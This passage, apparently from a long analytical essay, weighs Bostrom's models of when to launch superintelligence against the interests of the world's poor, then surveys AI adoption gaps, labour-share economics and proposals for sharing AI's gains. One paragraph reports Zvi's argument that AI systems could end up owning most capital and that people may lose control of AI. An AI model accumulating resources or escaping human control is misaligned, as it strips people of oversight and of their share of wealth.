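| More years in total | people whose whole lives will be short | earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
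| More years, but only up to about 70 | people who may die before 70 | much later |

Bostrom rejects the second view with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. He thinks their claims are equal, or that the 20-year-old's is stronger. The third view makes their claims equal and is closest to measuring well-being over a whole life, as prioritarians usually do. However, its effect is unclear in poor countries, where many children die very young, and these countries matter most to a donor choosing between AI work and bed nets.

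Bostrom calls the fourth view the "full cup" because it treats a life as something that can fill up. It favours delay because a failed launch could stop the young from reaching 70, while the old have little to lose. He thinks we doubt the value of life after 70 mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AI might end. Even now, old people seem to value their lives highly. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

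### Priority for people who would die young

Bostrom gives extra weight to people who would be badly off without AI. An ex post prioritarian bases the weight on how people's lives actually turn out, including lives that a failed launch cuts short. This can count strongly against taking the risk, because failure would leave young children with very short lives, while most of the years gained from success would go to lives that were already long.

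Suppose each good year adds one unit of lifetime well-being and success gives everyone 1,400 more years. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting for each of three people if the alternative is never to launch.

| Person | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, would otherwise die at 45 | 99% | 90% | 66% |
| Aged 30, would otherwise die at 70 | 97% | 78% | 42% |
| Aged 2, would otherwise die at 70 | 95% | 46% | 3% |

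Bostrom is right that the person with less to lose should accept more risk. But a stronger priority weight lowers the limit for all three, especially the child. A launch exposes everyone to the same risk, so the limit for a whole population lies between the individual limits. If there is one such child for every 49 adults who would live to 70, the population's limit is about 32 percent at γ = 2.

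Bostrom's own models include a similar effect. When he assumes that each extra year matters less to someone who already has many, the best delays get longer. He treats this diminishing value as a fact about what benefits a person, and then adds priority as a separate weight on people's interests. Whether the priority weight favours an earlier or later launch depends on whether we apply it ex ante or ex post.

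### Whether the poor would share the gains

The timing models also assume that success benefits everyone. Bostrom notes that the country leading AI development and the people who take part in a successful launch might gain more than others, but he does not examine this question in the paper. A donor concerned with the poor would find it hard to ignore.

Suppose a rich person expects 40 more good years without AI, a poor person expects the equivalent of 15, and successful AI would give each of them 100. If they care only about their average number of good years, the rich person should accept a risk of death of up to 60 percent and the poor person up to 85 percent. But if the poor person has only a one-in-five chance of sharing the gains and otherwise lives as before, success would give them 32 good years on average. The highest risk they should accept then falls to about 53 percent, which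 is below the rich person's 60 percent.

The last column of the table uses Bostrom's formula to find the best delay for each person if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

| Person | Good years without AI | Average good years if AI succeeds | Highest risk worth accepting | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 40 | 100 | 60% | 14 years |
| Poor, certain to share the gains | 15 | 100 | 85% | 4 years |
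| Poor, one-in-five chance | 15 | 32 | 53% | 8 years |
| Poor, one-in-five chance, left with 5 years if excluded | 15 | 24 | 38% | 12 years |
| Poor, one-in-five chance, with 40 good years thanks to aid | 40 | 52 | 23% | 23 years |

The two limits are equal when the poor person's chance of sharing the gains is about 26 percent. Below that, the poor have less reason than the rich to accept a gamble between AI now and no AI ever.

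On timing, however, the poor person in the third row still wants AI sooner than the rich person does, because someone with only 15 years left is quite likely to die during a long delay. But if the poor person will live as long as the rich one, and the 15 years represent 40 years lived in hardship, the best delay for them is about 15 years, slightly longer than the rich person's. So poor access can reverse the argument for speed when people's lives are hard, but may only weaken it when their lives are short.

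The fourth row describes people whom AI harms if they don't share in its gains, for example by taking their jobs. In the last row, which may matter most to a donor, aid gives the poor person a life as long and good as the rich person's, but the chance of sharing AI's gains stays at one in five. The best delay then rises from 8 years to 23. Bostrom makes the same point about medicine in general, arguing that if we became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI.

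Bed nets can already cheaply prevent many of the early deaths that give poor people a reason to want AI soon. A donor who wants to help people with little time left can therefore pay for nets, which save lives even if AI development is slow. The argument for faster development is stronger for people dying of cancer or old age, whom aid can't save, though many of them are rich.

### Häggström's criticism and other objections

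The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds it shocking that someone with Bostrom's record should argue for haste. His first complaint is that Bostrom's paper ignores future generations. In the 1,400-year model with a starting risk of 50 percent, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations could wait about 20 years instead of 9, which would lower the risk at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent.

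Bostrom says that he has left the interests of future people for later work and that his results don't imply any particular policy. Working out what a moral view implies can be useful even if we are only partly confident in it. Häggström answers this sort of defence by arguing that Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, because policymakers may act on the paper before a sequel exists.

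Bostrom says in a footnote to the paper that the risk of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. This raises another difficulty, because the simple model then gives the same score to a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97 percent of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. The second would horrify most of us. An ex post egalitarian can say that the first is less bad because people share one fate, as Ann and Bob did when a single coin decided for both. But anyone who cares about later generations should think the first is worse, since the 240 million survivors in the second case could rebuild.

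The models also leave out bad survival, and including it should lower the limits given in the tables. The poor would have the least power to protect themselves in such a world.

Häggström also argues that the paper counts people's well-being but mostly ignores what they want. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent risk of being killed by AI in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their families. Grandparents may accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

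Häggström would require consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Since most people live in low- and middle-income countries, this would give the poor far more influence over AI than they have now. It would also test the claim that they have the most to gain from faster development. The survey in Ghana and Kenya that GiveWell used for its moral weights offers a small clue to how they might answer, though it didn't cover AI. Respondents put a high value on averting deaths, which suggests they wouldn't risk their lives lightly for wealth, but they might still take some risk for better medicine.

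### What slowing the frontier would cost the poor

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower progress in the most capable AI systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent the time making them safe. Amodei also believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his own view a delay could postpone those cures. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the call. The plan would not stop companies from training models, so the poor would lose only the benefits that depend on faster progress in the most capable systems.

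Worldwide, 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. If the 811 million people in extreme poverty die at the world's average rate, about 6.3 million of them die each year. If AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would mean 6.3 million more deaths among the poor. If AI could prevent only half of the deaths, and only a fifth of the poor had access to it, the figure would be about 630,000.

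The table also shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of extinction to save as many poor people as die because of the delay, with every death weighted equally.

| Delay | Poor lives lost if AI would save everyone | Required cut in risk | Poor lives lost with half preventable and one-fifth access | Required cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.3 million | 0.8 points | 630,000 | 0.08 points |
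| 2 years | 12.6 million | 1.6 points | 1.3 million | 0.16 points |
| 10 years | 63 million | 7.8 points | 6.3 million | 0.8 points |

If the risk is 10 percent and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by one percentage point. This is enough to justify a one-year delay for the sake of the poor alone, even if AI would save all of them immediately. If the risk is 5 percent, the same work removes half a percentage point, which is enough only on the more cautious assumptions about what AI would do for them. If the people AI saved went on to live for centuries, each life lost to delay would count for more than it does in the table.

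These estimates also assume that AI's benefits reach the poor at once. New treatments need clinical trials, and Bostrom expects medical advances from systems just short of superintelligence to take time to spread. If a cure reaches poor countries ten years after rich ones, shortening that gap by two years would make up for a two-year slowdown. Aid could also make up for part of the loss. At the price of the Congo nets, averting 630,000 deaths would cost about $2.6 billion, although the price would rise once donors had paid for nets in the places that need them most.

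Writers disagree about how long a slowdown would need to be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists poverty reduction among the benefits that drew him to AI, and says that pausing development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an international agreement, and that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. If Lifland is right, the last row of the table is more relevant than the first two. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. An indefinite pause would harm the poor much more than a delay of a year or two, unless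 aid and ordinary medicine could give them longer lives in the meantime.

Bostrom accepts some pauses. In his more detailed models, safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so the best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it. Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because AI models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He believes today's models are already good enough to learn from, whereas Bostrom would do most of the waiting after the system is finished.

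If a pause is badly run, poor people could also die waiting for treatments without the world becoming any safer. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. Computing hardware might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance more suddenly and dangerously once the pause ended.

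## How AI's benefits and risks are divided between rich and poor countries

The earlier examples used an invented one-in-five chance of sharing AI's gains, and nobody can measure access to technology that doesn't exist yet. But several organizations have measured who owned and used AI in 2025 and 2026, and their figures show that people in the poorest countries used very little of it.

### Ownership, electricity and language

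The leading listed AI companies are based in the United States, China, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) are on course to invest about $775 billion in 2026, compared with the $427 billion that South Africa's economy produced in 2025.

A country doesn't have to own a frontier model to benefit from AI. Several companies publish "open" models that anyone can download and adapt, and older capabilities quickly become cheap. In 2022, the smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that store what a model has learned. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion, small enough to run on a phone or laptop, did as well. The price of the same amount of output at that level fell from about $20 to a few cents. However,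 the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has fallen steadily since 2020. Running even an open model for millions of people also requires chips and data centres that the major powers largely control.

Users also need electricity and an internet connection. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), about 98 percent of people in the Global North (roughly the rich countries) have electricity and 90 percent use the internet, compared with 89 and 66 percent in the Global South. Basic digital skills are also less common in the South, at 48 percent compared with 70 percent in the North. Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (November 2025) estimated that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to take part in an AI economy.

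Some of the places where a donor might want AI to help have much worse conditions than the Global South's average. In rural sub-Saharan Africa in 2024, 32 percent of schools had no regular electricity and 68 percent had no consistent internet access. Across sub-Saharan Africa as a whole, 89 percent of 10-year-olds couldn't read and understand a simple text. Some services answer spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so people can use them without internet access or the ability to read.

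Language is another obstacle, because a few languages dominate the text that models learn from. In Microsoft's data, GPT-3.5 scored 70 percent on a general knowledge test in English and 50 percent in Japanese, while the later GPT-4o scored 89 and 80 percent. Japan's rate of AI use rose by about a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, and Microsoft gives the models' better Japanese as one likely reason. Speakers of most African languages can't count on the same improvement, because far less digital text exists in their languages. One project to help, described in Nairametrics' *Microsoft warns Africa risks becoming AI consumer, cites weak adoption* (2026), has a budget of $5.5 million.

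### Who uses AI

Estimates of the gap in AI use between rich and poor countries range from very small to enormous because they measure different things. Anthropic scores each country's use of its model Claude relative to the country's population, with 1 as the average.

| Measured by | What it counts | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | People aged 15 to 64 who used generative AI, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% (North) | 15.4% (South) |
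| World Bank | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 | nearly 25% (high-income) | 4.7% (lower-middle-income), 0.7% (low-income) |
| Anthropic | Claude use relative to population, September 2025 report | 4.6 (Singapore), 2.9 (Canada) | 0.27 (India), 0.2 (Nigeria) |
| World Bank | Formal firms with 5 to 19 workers that use AI chatbots, 2026 | about 25% (United States) | about 20% (average of six countries) |

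Microsoft starts from anonymized data on the use of its own software, then adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. Its figures imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South, most of them in middle-income countries, so the South's average is a weak guide to use in the poorest ones. The ChatGPT figures show low-income countries separately. The rate of use there was about one thirty-sixth of the rate in high-income countries. These figures cover only people who are online, so the gap between whole populations was even wider.

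*The Next Great Divergence*, a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), gives a higher figure for all AI tools together, with close to 5 percent of people using them in many low-income countries, compared with two in three in some rich ones. It puts the number of users worldwide at 1.2 billion, nearly 70 percent of them in developing countries. Microsoft's figures imply almost the same share for the South, which has lower rates of use but many more people.

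Income explains part of this pattern. Anthropic found that countries with 1 percent higher income per person used Claude 0.7 percent more. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. But Strauss (2026) points out in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* that the relationship doesn't hold among middle-income countries in Anthropic's data. Governments in those countries may therefore be able to raise AI use without waiting for incomes to rise.

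The survey of firms has the most hopeful results, but it covers few of the people a donor worries about most. Its six poorer countries are India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and it includes only formal firms with at least five workers. In low- and lower-middle-income countries, nearly 90 percent of people work in firms with fewer than ten workers, and more than half work for themselves. Nairametrics can therefore report that Nigeria's formal businesses use AI about as much as American ones, even though Nigerians as a whole use Claude at a fifth of the average rate.

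### Trials in health, schools and farming

Some cheap AI tools have done well in trials in poor countries. In Ghana, students used a mathematics tutor called Rori by text message for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months. In a randomized trial, it raised their scores by about as much as a year of ordinary learning and cost about $5 per student to run.

Another randomized trial, in 40 Kenyan health facilities, tested PROMPTS, a service that answers new and expectant mothers' questions in Swahili. Mothers with access to it learned more and sought care more often. The World Bank reports these results but not whether PROMPTS reduced deaths, so a donor can't compare it directly with bed nets.

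In the Indian state of Telangana, AI weather forecasts changed how small farmers planned their season. Some spent up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. In Kenya, an AI business adviser on WhatsApp helped only the small businesses that were already doing well, whose owners were better at choosing which advice to follow. A prioritarian would value such a tool less than its average benefit suggests, because the gains go to the better-off among the poor.

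Medical screening also looks promising. AI imaging in Bangladesh let clinics check nearly 40 percent more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. In India, a tool that analyzes the sound of coughs flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis, but this figure doesn't measure how many healthy people it also flagged.

AI tools from rich countries sometimes fail in poorer ones. A British system for identifying likely Covid-19 patients did much worse on data from Vietnam, and a system in Nigeria recommended too many laboratory tests because it reflected the practices of richer hospitals. A system that screens for diabetic eye disease rejected more than 20 percent of nurses' photographs because of the lighting in their clinics. Good evidence is also scarce. The World Bank calculates that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the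 quality or efficiency of care.

All of these tools use existing models, so poor countries could gain a good deal from electricity, local data and better trials even if progress in frontier AI slowed.

### Income and export jobs

People in poor countries can help build AI and still receive little of the income. In 2023, Kenyan workers who labelled training data for frontier models earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, just above the legal minimum of about $1.20. Developing countries supply about half the world's exports of products used to build AI systems, but the largest exporters among them are China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand, none of which is a low-income country.

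A larger worry is that AI will take away one of the ways poor countries have grown their economies. India and the Philippines have created many jobs by running call centres and doing office work for foreign companies, which send the work there because wages are lower. Suppose a customer call costs $6 with an American worker, $2 with a Filipino worker and $1 with AI. Once the AI is good enough, the company has no reason to send the call abroad unless the cost of the Filipino worker falls below $1. Robots that can handle complex tasks could have the same effect on factory exports.

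There are some signs of this already. One large freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39 percent in 2025, mostly in work that AI can easily replace. In India, generative AI reduced job postings for the most exposed white-collar occupations, especially for beginners. But one platform may not represent the whole industry, and the World Bank also cites studies that find no measurable effect on outsourcing. Other studies suggest that AI could increase outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive. Employment in developing countries has so far grown in the sectors most exposed to AI.

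Most jobs in poor countries are harder to automate because they involve manual work. The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) gives these estimates for generative AI:

| Countries | Jobs at risk of automation | Jobs in which AI could raise productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low- and middle-income | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| High-income | 14.2% | 18.7% |

These estimates are based on which tasks in each job AI could do, not on actual job losses. They suggest that few people in extreme poverty would lose their present work to a chatbot. The harm to them would come later, if the better-paid jobs that they or their children might have taken never appeared. Those who do lose work may have little to fall back on, since social insurance covers relatively few people in developing countries. According to UNDP, the share of jobs exposed to AI is nearly twice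 as large for women as for men.

### Exposure to AI's dangers

Poor countries are probably easier targets for AI-aided cyberattacks because many of their governments and firms have old computer systems and few people who can detect an intrusion. They also have fewer defences against AI-generated falsehoods. In 2025, Africa had 66 active fact-checking organizations, or one for every 23 million people, while Europe had 139, or one for every 5 million. AI can also help with defence. In South Africa, people who received AI-assisted fact-checks on WhatsApp every two weeks for six months became better at recognizing new misinformation.

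Governments themselves can be a source of AI risk. The World Bank reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import AI surveillance technology, such as facial recognition, after political unrest. Such surveillance is a small-scale version of one kind of bad survival.

The collapse of an AI investment boom in rich countries could also hurt people in developing countries who never benefited from it, because those countries depend on a few large economies to buy their exports. Data centres may raise the price of electricity where it is already scarce.

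If someone used AI to design a dangerous disease, poor countries would have fewer doctors to treat it, although their younger populations might partly protect them, as in the earlier comparison of death rates. The argument that the poor are more exposed to disease, cyberattack and economic shock is based on their weaker defences, not on a count of past losses.

### Who has a say in frontier AI

The companies and governments that control advanced AI are mostly in the United States and China. They can also limit other countries' access because they control chips and data centres. Many poor countries have barely begun to form a national position on AI. By June 2026, more than 80 countries had published an AI strategy, including over half of high-income countries but only one of 25 low-income countries, Rwanda.

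The United Nations gives poor countries a more formal role. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN says the panel's 40 experts come from every region and serve independently of any government or company. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel warned that AI's benefits won't be shared equitably unless governments cooperate and invest in infrastructure and skills, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*.

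The first dialogue took place in Geneva that month. In remarks the UN (2026) published beforehand, the Secretary-General promised "every nation at the same table" and said he would propose ways to help countries build their capacity to deal with AI. The next session will be in New York in May 2027.

Poor countries can use these meetings to raise concerns, but they don't gain a vote on frontier systems. According to Fudan University, the panel provides scientific evidence and the dialogue is a place to discuss policy. Neither is responsible for approving or stopping a company's next model. Häggström, by contrast, would require worldwide majority consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

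### Whether the gaps are widening

Microsoft has repeated its measurement enough times to show a trend. The latest figures below come from Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026).

| Period | Use in the North | Use in the South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
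| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly changed, because use grew by about a quarter in both groups. An egalitarian who adds up absolute gaps will think inequality is getting worse, while one who prefers a relative measure like the Gini coefficient will see little change.

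Microsoft's next figures may show a narrower gap even if AI use among the poor hasn't changed. ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* reports that Microsoft doesn't yet count all new AI services and will broaden its measure in the next edition, which should raise China's rate in particular. China is almost certainly in Microsoft's South, since that group contains four-fifths of the world's working-age people.

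Anthropic's researchers found no evidence that countries with low Claude use were catching up or that those with high use were pulling away, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Ranks Among Top Claude Users But Anthropic Flags Widening AI Divide*. They examined a million Claude conversations and a million records of business use from one week in November 2025. The ChatGPT figures for low-income countries are from a single date, so they can't show whether the poorest are catching up.

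AI has spread much faster than earlier technologies. Poorer countries adopted the steam engine widely about 80 years after rich ones began using it, and the delay was about 40 years for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. This gives some reason to expect that later advances will also spread quickly, though medical treatments could spread more slowly because they need clinics and staff, while ChatGPT can be used on a phone.

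Forecasts of income are much less certain than measurements of use. The African Development Bank estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion to Africa's output by 2035 if development is inclusive. UNDP, whose report focuses on Asia and the Pacific, thinks AI could eventually raise annual growth by about two percentage points. The World Bank expects productivity gains to be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in developing countries if present trends continue. Wider use of AI in advanced economies accounts for about two-thirds of that difference, so the difference would shrink if poorer countries caught up in use.

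In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2 to 3.6 percent a year in advanced economies and from 4.1 to 4.9 percent in developing ones. Developing countries would grow faster than without AI but catch up with advanced economies more slowly. If these rates continued, developing countries' total output would take about 56 years to double relative to that of advanced economies, compared with about 25 years without AI.

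## Lasting inequality as a reason to work on the distribution of AI's gains

Some economists fear that if AI widens the gap between rich and poor countries, later growth would not close it. If they are right, a donor who gives extra weight to the worst-off might do more good by influencing who gets AI's gains than by buying bed nets. The argument has four steps, which rest on different kinds of claims.

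| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital (machines, software, buildings and everything else productive except labour). | Economics, if we assume a forecast of what AI will be able to do |
| The owners are few, and most of them live in rich countries. | A fact about today and a forecast that it will stay true |
| Their wealth brings power, which they use to keep their position indefinitely. | A political forecast |
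| Work on distribution now would therefore help the worst-off for longer than aid does, and that makes it more valuable. | Ethics, with a forecast that the work can succeed |

Lock-in is the usual word for a distribution of wealth or power, or a set of governing values, becoming so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely.

### Capital and labour shares under advanced AI

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) show in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* how AI could make a poor country poorer in absolute terms, not only relative to others. In their model, the country exports simple goods that take a lot of labour to make. World output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital and L is labour, so owners of capital receive a share α of all income. An invention that lets machines do more of the work raises α.

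If there are two units of capital for each unit of labour and α rises from a third to a half, world output grows by 12 percent and the income of capital owners by 68 percent, but wages fall by 16 percent. If α starts at a third, a small increase raises output but lowers wages whenever there are between 1 and about 4.5 units of capital per unit of labour. With more capital than that, labour is so scarce that wages rise too.

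Workers may recover in the long run, because higher returns encourage people to build more capital. In the version of the model with only capital and labour, workers end up better off as long as savers don't start to demand a higher return. But if production also needs something scarce, such as land or minerals, its owners can take all the gains, and workers can lose permanently. A government could tax the winners within its own country and compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries.

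Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, consider what would happen if machines could do all work. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth becomes increasingly concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt this. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. Extra machines are worth less when there aren't enough people to run them, so saving by the rich has tended to lower the return on capital and raise wages. In developed countries, capital's share of income has stayed between 20 and 40 percent.

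Whether this continues depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily capital replaces labour. In the standard model, the ratio of capital income to labour income changes in proportion to

(K/L)^(1 − 1/σ).

If capital owners start with a third of all income and capital per worker grows a hundredfold, their share falls to 0.5 percent when σ is ½ but rises to 83 percent when σ is 2. Most estimates for the past put σ below 1, though labour-saving inventions have kept the owners' actual share from collapsing. Trammell and Patel expect AI to push σ well above 1, so that owners eventually receive nearly all income.

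Income would then be at least as unequal as wealth. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth. The highest Gini coefficient for income on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years, they have been able to grow quickly by giving modern equipment to workers who previously had little. If labour no longer limits production, countries' incomes would stay roughly proportional to the capital they started with. Minerals would not help the Congo much, because owners of natural resources receive only about 5 percent of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

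### How extreme and how permanent the gap would be

The economist Brian Albrecht thinks Trammell and Patel describe a very unlikely endpoint. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he explains that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines replace people perfectly at every task or capital grows forever. Capital can grow forever only if its return, after depreciation, stays above the 3 to 5 percent that savers demand, however much capital there already is. A shortage of land or energy could push the return below that level. So could rapid progress in AI, because it makes last year's machines obsolete and investors have to cover that loss. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60 or 80 percent and stop.

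The case for work on distribution doesn't require capital's share of income to reach 100 percent, but a lower share changes who needs help. If world output grows tenfold and labour's share falls from two-thirds to 30 percent, average wages still rise to 4.5 times their current level, while owners' income rises to 21 times its current level. Most workers would be far richer than now. The people most at risk would be those in the country that Korinek and Stiglitz describe, whose exports lose their value and who own almost no capital.

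Inequality could persist even if it stopped growing. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that everyone will have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes will grow at the same rate and nobody will catch up. Trammell and Patel think the rich will pull further ahead, because they save more and can invest in private companies that small investors can't. If a large fortune grows by 10 percent a year and a small one by 8 percent, the ratio between them doubles every 38 years.

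Families and foundations have often lost their fortunes by spending them. Trammell and Patel expect trusts, perhaps with AI systems that can't break their instructions, to make such losses rarer. They also take seriously the worry that a ruling elite with a robotic army could ignore the public. On one account of history, democracy spread because industry depended on workers who could organize, and workers would lose that power if nobody needed them. Trammell and Patel think people could still keep democratic control, but only if they plan for it.

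The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, doubts that human property rights would last in such a world. He argues that if AI systems can own capital, they will end up with most of it, and that if people lose control of AI, the shares people own will be worthless. He quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still obeying the property laws of 2025. A permanent human aristocracy is therefore much less certain than a rising capital share. But if these critics are right, the alternative to that aristocracy may be extinction or survival in bad conditions rather than equality.

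### Schmidt and Juijn on inequality over time

Another reason to work on distribution is that inequality may itself do harm. In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn (2021) find good evidence that reducing income inequality within rich countries would benefit those countries in the short term, somewhat weaker evidence that it would benefit them over centuries, and a speculative case that inequality raises existential risk.

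The short-term case rests mainly on diminishing marginal utility. In the cited studies, doubling a household's income adds about 0.3 points to life satisfaction on a ten-point scale, whether the household starts at $10,000 or $80,000. Inequality also seems to make people with low incomes less happy by reducing trust and making society feel unfair.

Over longer periods, economic growth matters more. Published studies disagree about whether inequality helps or harms growth. Schmidt and Juijn trust most a 2014 study of rich countries, in which a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient, on a 100-point scale, was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth a year. The harm came from the bottom 40 percent of households falling behind. The study found no harm when the very rich became richer, so it offers little support for worrying about AI billionaires as long as other people's incomes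 keep up.

Schmidt and Juijn suggest several ways in which inequality could increase existential risk:

- Rich countries with more inequality seem to emit more carbon, which worsens climate change and may lead to conflict over water and migration.
- Wealthy groups can capture public institutions, which then do less to prevent disasters. Low trust makes it harder for citizens to act together.
- Inequality may polarize politics, and polarization makes conflict and arms races more likely, including races to build AI.
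- More equal societies may encourage cooperation and concern for outsiders, so that good judgment keeps pace with dangerous technology.

The evidence for these links is mostly correlational. In the US House of Representatives, for example, polarization has tracked income inequality with a correlation of up to 0.95. But Schmidt and Juijn say that polarization may also cause inequality, or something else may cause both. They defend using weak evidence by arguing that "research that empirically tests human extinction is unlikely to get ethics approval".

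Schmidt and Juijn also consider objections to reducing inequality. Wealthy donors pay for much of the work on existential risk, though Schmidt and Juijn reply that moderately lower income inequality would still leave some people very rich. Greater equality might also speed up growth, which could bring dangerous technology before people are ready for it. They can't tell whether growth raises or lowers existential risk overall, and conclude only tentatively that longtermists should favour less inequality.

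For a donor comparing AI work with global poverty, the larger problem is that Schmidt and Juijn leave out inequality between countries. They mention that some policies, such as allowing low-skilled migration, can reduce global inequality while increasing domestic inequality. A campaign for equality among Americans could therefore slightly reduce existential risk while doing nothing for people in the Congo, or even harm them if it kept migrants out.

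### Proposals for sharing AI's gains

Under a windfall commitment, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the best-known version, the Windfall Clause, in 2020. Suppose world output is $110 trillion a year and a company has promised to give away a fifth of any profit above 1 percent of world output. If its profit reached 2 percent, it would owe $220 billion a year, or about $270 for each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty, who now live on less than $1,100 a year.

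Such a promise costs little to make, because the company will probably never have to pay. It may also be easy to abandon. OpenAI once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that was to go to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares. No leading AI developer had publicly signed the Windfall Clause by the end of 2025.

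Shared public ownership would give people an income from capital even if they could no longer earn wages. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that companies give shares to a national fund when they receive government help or build on publicly funded research. Alaska already has such a fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. In an April 2026 paper, OpenAI proposed a similar fund for AI. The paper also recommends higher taxes on capital gains and on corporate income from AI, according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the paper a starting point, not a prescription.

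According to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company had received more than 400 responses by June and was choosing grant recipients. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans*, writes on an investors' website that OpenAI and the Trump administration were discussing a donation of 1 to 5 percent of the company's equity. A 5 percent stake in a $1 trillion company would provide about $6 a year for each American if the fund paid out 4 percent of its holdings annually. The fund would matter to people's incomes only if AI companies grew enormously. As Miller describes it, the money would go to US residents, so the world's poorest people would receive nothing.

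Transfers across borders would reach the world's worst-off people. Korinek and Stiglitz would welcome a basic income that covers every person in the world, though they think the focus for now should be on creating jobs. A dollar a day for everyone in extreme poverty would cost about $300 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of world output. No government or international body has adopted such a scheme.

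Korinek and Stiglitz also propose a global minimum tax on capital. The nearest existing policy is a 2021 agreement among more than 130 countries to tax large multinationals' profits at 15 percent or more. The United States later secured an exemption for its own companies. The agreement doesn't reserve any of the revenue for poor countries.

Finally, governments or companies could provide computing power by giving hospitals, schools and researchers free time on AI systems or by paying for local data centres. OpenAI's paper treats access to AI as a basic need, like literacy or electricity. India's government already subsidizes chips for researchers and start-ups. Such support can help people quickly, but chips become obsolete within a few years, and free computing time doesn't give people a share in the companies that supply it.

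### When everyone gets richer but the gap widens

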